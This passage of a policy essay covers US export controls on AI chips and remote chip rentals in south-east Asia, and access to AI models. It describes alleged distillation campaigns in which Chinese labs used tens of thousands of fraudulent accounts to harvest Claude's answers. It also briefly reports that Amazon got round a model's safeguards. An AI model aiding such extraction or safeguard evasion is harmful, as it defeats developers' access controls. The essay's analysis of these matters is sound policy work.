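The numbers cannot show where the chips were or who owned them. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, claimed that Moonshot had both acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand (Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). The traces in Moonshot's Kimi K3 could have come from either set of servers. The smuggling operation that supposedly supplied DeepSeek relied on eight-chip servers, which are easier to move than larger systems. Four of the six models matched the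 GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72, so rented chips seem somewhat more likely for those four. This is only weak evidence, since smugglers may move larger systems too.

DePue estimates that the final training runs used about 500 to 3,000 Blackwells each. His best estimates for five runs total roughly 6,600 to 9,250 chips. He does not count Kimi K3.1-Pro separately because it may be a further-trained version of K3. If these figures are about right, a leak that is small by industry standards is enough to train several leading models. However, the newest models he could test from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

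### Why Chinese companies rented chips in south-east Asia

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, when BIS tightened its ban on sales to China. National Law Review (2026) traces this to a gap in an October 2023 rule. The rule required a licence to export chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not mention renting. A Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell server in Malaysia could apparently rent one from its Malaysian owner. Demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

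Some of the chips probably went on to China. Comparing customs records, as researchers did for Russia, can help find those chips, but it can't detect rentals, because renting computing across a border leaves no customs record.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access to computing rented abroad could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

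The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, were being installed in a single project in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. If they were B200s, they would have as much computing power as 82,000 H200s. Politicians in Washington spent most of the year arguing about Nvidia's licensed sales to China. In the quarter to October 2026, the revenue from those sales could have paid for about the same number of H200s.

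### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to limit this build-up in January 2025, just before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. The countries in between, including Malaysia and Singapore, each had a standard cap of 790 million TPP for 2025–27, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators could get more. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer a year, about 1,700 H100s, did not need a licence.

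ByteDance's 36,000 chips would come to about 1.3 billion TPP. That one project would have been more than one and a half times Malaysia's standard cap, so the operator would have needed special approval.

With a cap, officials do not need to know who uses each chip. If a country can import only 50,000 chips, its companies cannot pass on or rent out more than that. But the cap also limits honest buyers, and the industry and American allies protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The bureau never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how the caps would have worked.

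The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials came to fear Chinese companies had meanwhile bought Nvidia Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries.

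BIS answered on 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement, that the requirement had applied all along. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that BIS did not tell legitimate data centres to stop using chips they had already installed.

### The rule of November 2026

The government released a replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

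The first part of the rule covers renting. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit is 757 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each, or about 333 B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

Linked data centres that share work count as one. A Chinese company could still rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected operators and use them quite effectively to answer users' questions. But if it used them together to train one large model, the data centres would probably count as linked, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly.

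The table shows how long DePue's five training runs would take on 333 chips. It assumes that the runs used B200s or GB200s and that a smaller group of chips is as efficient as a larger one.

| Model | Blackwells used (best estimate) | Time needed on 333 chips |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | about 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | about 6 months |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | about 10 months |
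| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 15–18 months |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | about 18 months |

DePue's estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even so, the limit would make it impractical to train the largest of these models on rented chips without a licence, since a model that takes 18 months to train would be out of date when it was finished. A company willing to wait could still train the smaller ones. Companies would also keep the models they have already trained.

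The limit does not apply to chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. An operator that already rents more than the limit to Chinese customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The second part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a local competitor needs one. The exemption does not apply to the renting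 limit.

The security argument for exempting American companies is that Washington can inspect and punish them more easily. But the exemption also gives them an advantage over local operators, so host countries will find it hard to see the rule as purely a security measure.

Officials also say they will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Those countries could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls, which would apply the supplier game's penalty for selling to a whole country. These penalties could be quite effective, because these data centres depend on American chips and Huawei cannot make enough to replace them.

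### Was renting already illegal?

BIS claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. On its reading, chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. For example, if ByteDance rented 6,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s, the exporter would have needed a licence since 2023, but not if ByteDance rented only 4,000. The new rule requires a licence in both cases. BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule, as it now interprets it, to report themselves.

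BIS's earlier behaviour makes its claims about past rentals hard to accept. It had advised companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider does not ship anything to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has not passed, which would give it authority over such services. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded years earlier that it lacked this authority (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past rentals "contestable".

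BIS has a weak case for ordinary cloud services and a better one where an operator bought chips specifically for one Chinese tenant, since those chips plausibly were "for" that tenant. A court could also find that the new limit exceeds what Congress has authorised, although the government's legal position is stronger when it regulates the export of the chips than when it regulates the rental.

### Checking customers and locating chips

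The limit on renting computing power depends on data centres knowing their customers. A chip seller must now obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre does not provide these records, the law presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. The rule also covers customers outside China, such as a company in Singapore, that train a model for a Chinese company.

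Data-centre operators have the same reason to overlook violations as the sellers that Bucy's task force distrusted, and a shell company can hide its owners. But operators can check on customers more easily than a machine-tool maker could. They can see how many chips a customer uses each day, they receive payments for as long as the work continues, and they can stop the service if they discover a problem. The use of 2,000 chips at once for two months is hard to hide, even if the user's identity is unclear.

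For smuggling, the chip's location matters more. One way to check it is to measure how quickly the chip responds to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, including the trip there and back, is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost twice as far. The check can only set a maximum distance, because a slow network also delays the response.

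Repeated checks of this kind could have exposed the scheme The Information described, in which chips were moved after passing an inspection. BIS does too few inspections to keep returning to the same servers. Nvidia is developing a feature to locate Blackwell and later chips, and Congress is considering whether to require tracking. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, but losing contact with it would give officials a reason to visit its registered address. The visit would not recover the chip, and the feature would not help with chips that lack it.

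A location check also cannot detect renting, since the chip is where it should be. Customer checks do little to stop smuggling if the data centre itself is involved. The United States therefore needs both checks, especially because stricter rules on renting make smuggling more attractive. A company that could rent Blackwells in Malaysia had little reason to pay smugglers for them.

### Replies and early effects

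Singapore said it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring how to secure "trusted access" to chips for them. A few days earlier, Malaysia had said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of powerful chips (박 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Both statements suggest the host governments would rather satisfy Washington than defy it. European governments did defy it in 1982 by ordering their firms to deliver, but those firms were making most of the equipment themselves.

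Beijing condemned the restrictions and promised to protect its interests. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* quotes an economist who thinks China could tighten its own export controls on critical minerals. The article also notes that Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, because those chips have never been exported. American cloud companies may not want to risk renting to them.

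Malaysia probably has the most to lose, as it gained most from the region's data-centre boom. Its former deputy trade minister Ong Kian Ming expects the rule to reduce demand at existing and new sites. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. He says some Malaysian deals were on hold before the rule came out. The rule itself cannot have caused those delays, though investors may have expected it.

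Under its new power, BIS will judge applications from data centres case by case, as it did with the H200. If it is equally generous after the February deadline, Chinese companies could keep most of the computing power they rent.

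## Access to AI models: companies that refuse, sell or publish

A Chinese company that cannot get enough chips to train a leading AI model can try to use one that someone else has trained. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, refuse to sell it access. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### How a model reaches its user

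A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and charge customers for answers, or it can publish the file. A thief can also copy it. The table shows what the developer still controls in each case.

| How the user gets the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Paid remote access | Choose customers, watch how they use the model, block some requests, cut anyone off |
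| Published weights | Set licence terms and decide whether to publish the next model |
| Stolen weights | Protect the next model better |

A developer that sells access to a model can later cut off that access. In June 2026 Anthropic began withdrawing two models from all its customers on the day the US government ordered it to restrict them. The Chinese developer Moonshot could not do the same with its open-weight model Kimi K3, because other people have copies on their own computers. Anyone who downloads or steals a model still needs chips to run it, so chip controls continue to limit how widely they can use it.

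The Bucy task force's reasoning suggests that selling a model's answers should be fairly safe, because the buyer can use the product but doesn't get the means to make it. But the task force also found that sellers pass on more know-how when they teach more actively, and a company whose model answers millions of a customer's questions is teaching very actively. The customer can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation.

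### What the refusals cost

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its other products in China. RTÉ credits their absence with spurring the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Their absence is probably only part of the explanation, because China blocks many foreign internet services and so would have given its own developers a large protected market anyway.

Anthropic did not sell to customers in China either, but Chinese companies could use its Claude models through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this route that September. The company now refuses any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another excluded region, wherever the organisation operates. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and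 work with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. BIS paused its own rule on affiliates, so Anthropic has been stricter than the US government on this point.

TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described Anthropic's ban as the first public move by a major American AI company to refuse customers because of who owns them. This is more accurate than Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), which called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, although OpenAI had already done so. TRT World put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

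Anthropic could evidently afford to refuse. Investors valued it at $183 billion at the time and at $965 billion in a later funding round. Refusing was also partly in its own interest, because a customer that copies Claude's abilities may become a competitor. A company with a commercial reason to refuse is less likely to give in when others sell.

It is harder to say who took the business. According to The Decoder, the ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all develop their own models. A smaller Chinese-owned company in Singapore could presumably switch to another American developer that restricted customers only by location. Resellers could also weaken the ban, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude on their cloud platforms. The Decoder reports that the ban extends beyond direct customers, but Anthropic relies on these companies to know who their own customers are.

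### How much delay a refusal buys

Open-weight developers supply their models to anyone, often for free. They can replace a competitor's sales without building a factory, because any number of users can download a published model and run it if they have the chips. How long a company's refusal delays a buyer therefore depends mainly on how soon somebody publishes an equally good model.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. On Epoch's estimate, if a developer refuses to sell a customer access to a model from the day it launches, the customer should get something comparable about four months later. If the developer sells access for three months and then refuses, the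 customer goes without for only about one month. A developer that refuses a customer every new model can keep that customer about four months behind for as long as the lag lasts, but it does not deny any particular level of ability for long.

That delay is much shorter than the one the pipe embargo caused for the Druzhba pipeline, and the buyer may save money. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance are driving the adoption of Chinese models in the United States.

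The four-month lag is an average, and a model that matches another on tests can still be less reliable at long or unusual tasks. The figure also comes from a period when Chinese developers could learn from the answers of American models. If a refusal stopped that, the lag might grow, and the refusal would then gain more than four months.

For a Chinese company, the best substitute may also be an unpublished Chinese model. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that Chinese models lag by seven months covers different models and a longer period than the four-month estimate, so the two don't show that the gap has narrowed.

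Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made these questions urgent in Washington. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that it had brought up a year's worth of unresolved policy debate in a single news cycle. The House Homeland Security Committee views Chinese open-weight models as a strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. It compares the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers bought and Congress later paid to remove.

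The comparison works for suppliers that still run or update the product, but less well for a downloaded file, which the user can keep running even if Moonshot loses interest or Beijing objects. Users would still depend on Chinese developers for newer versions. The committee also says these developers have begun to make money from their models. If they start keeping their best models for paying customers, open-weight models could fall further behind, although China would still have the better models.

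American companies that refuse Chinese customers therefore also face Chinese competitors at home. The committee concludes that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance, and its first recommendation is to build one. An American open-weight model could win back users in the United States and elsewhere, but anyone in China could download it too.

### The accusations of copying

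In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of doing the same with 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

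| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude alleged |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |

The Alibaba figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. DeepSeek, the best known of the first three laboratories, accounts for less than 1% of their combined exchanges. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and developers can use such grades to train a model by trial and error. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools.

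Anthropic said it had identified each of the first three laboratories with high confidence, partly from account data that matched particular researchers or senior staff. It said other companies had seen the same activity in some cases, but it did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for stricter chip controls, so independent confirmation would be valuable, though the US government has taken a similar view. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

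Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported on the letter for China's Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to protect a monopoly. Tian is right that distillation is normal. Anthropic itself says that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) also presents the dispute as a disagreement over what counts as copying and what is standard practice. But Tian's reply doesn't address the alleged fake accounts, which would break Anthropic's terms whatever Alibaba did with the answers.

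*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation from American models has spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial use, and Beijing encourages it so that manufacturers can afford AI. Much of this work produces small models for particular jobs, so it may help Chinese industry a great deal without bringing a Chinese laboratory any closer to the best American model.

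### How much copying could add

If each of the 28.8 million answers Alibaba allegedly collected were 1,000 words long, together they would contain about 29 billion words. Developers first train a large model on trillions of words, so copied answers could not replace that stage. They are more useful later, when a developer uses a smaller number of good examples to teach the model to write code or solve problems. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the results of an expensive query, because a team could keep the useful answers and train a model on them.

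Copying is better for catching up than for overtaking, since the copied model has to exist first. Anthropic says it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax kept needing newer American models, much as the Defense Department thought Soviet weapons makers kept needing new Western ideas. Each time MiniMax came back, Anthropic also had another chance to detect it and refuse it access.

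Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copied abilities, and the House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress rests on them. Neither gives a figure for the overall effect. The Reuters article is more cautious, noting that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut chip controls, because it lets developers get more ability from the chips they have. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls more important, because copying on a large scale itself takes advanced chips. This argument is strongest if chips limit how much a laboratory can copy. But Anthropic also reports that MiniMax managed 13 million exchanges while the controls were in force, which suggests that restricting access to Claude may be the better way to limit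 copying.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October 2026. The alleged distillation campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. If Chinese models now fall further behind in those skills than in others, copying probably contributed a lot to their earlier progress there. If they keep pace, their developers either didn't need answers from Anthropic's models or can still get them.

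The American government has mostly used threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that covert distillation on an industrial scale could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations. The same month, Commerce officials complained to Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Zhou found that by mid-October Washington had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

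Two bills would go further. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student opinion article, supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, arguing that it would give the United States time to develop its models safely. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards against them within 180 days, according to *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (The Korea Times, 2026). Voluntary standards could help companies share what they learn about these attacks, but a developer that wanted the revenue from selling access could ignore them.

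### The control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled model weights as well as setting its better-known caps on chips. The weights control covered closed models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. At the speed BIS uses to rate an H200, 10,000 of these chips would take just under four months to perform that many operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights to any country. BIS would normally have refused it, except for exports to a group of favoured countries that included Australia, Canada and Germany, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

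The rule did not cover open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. BIS had in effect made foreign availability part of the control. If open-weight models follow closed ones by four months, the rule would have controlled a closed model's weights for only about four months after its release. A developer could have freed its competitors' weights from the licence requirement by publishing a strong enough model.

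The November 2026 rule removed this unenforced control and an accompanying foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It would not have restricted distillation, which uses a model's answers, because the control covered only the model file.

The November rule may indirectly restrict access to some models. Its limit on rented computing also counts chips used by a company outside China that provides AI models to a Chinese company. If a developer served Chinese customers from a large data centre in Malaysia, the data centre's chip supplier could therefore need a licence, even if no Chinese company rented chips directly.

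### Models that can break into computers

Anthropic's Mythos models are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When the company introduced the first, Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, it gave access only to a group of key partners who would use it to secure important software. It later extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The company refused access to nearly everyone else, including most customers in the United States.

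Here a delay of a few months can have a lasting benefit, because a flaw that defenders have fixed stays fixed. Suppose the model finds 1,000 serious flaws and the partners can fix 150 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, the partners will have fixed 600 and left 400 open. After seven months, the partners could have fixed them all. These numbers are invented, and users also have to install the fixes, but the example shows why the difference between the two ends of the UK institute's range matters.

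Selling a model to only a small group of customers also makes it harder to copy. Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help Alibaba approach Mythos Preview's abilities. But if Alibaba could reach only the models on general sale, it was distilling models weaker than Mythos Preview.

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the public with extra safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

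Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the demonstration had found only minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This was a foreign-availability argument, but the model it named was American, and the US government could restrict it too. A comparable Chinese or open-weight model would have been better evidence that the order was futile.

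With this order, Commerce for the first time controlled a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, and treated remote access as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software was not an export. The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

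Anthropic's own policy was already meant to do most of what the worldwide order did to China. Most of the harm fell on American and allied users, some of whom needed the model for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted some allies' cyber capabilities. Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on security for future releases and to report malicious activity, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

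The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It announced the limited release on 26 June, so the two companies were under similar limits for only about four days before Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.

Both limits depend on attackers being unable to get an equivalent elsewhere. They probably couldn't when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, but they may be able to now. With a lag of four to seven months from the spring, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between about August and the end of November 2026. Mythos may have been further ahead than usual, so the wait could be longer than average. The House committee's description of Chinese models as near-frontier in November concerns their general performance, not their hacking ability.

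If a Chinese laboratory publishes such a model, the United States could not use a licence requirement to recall it. Attackers and defenders would get the model on the same day, and both could use it to find any flaws that Anthropic's partners had not yet fixed.
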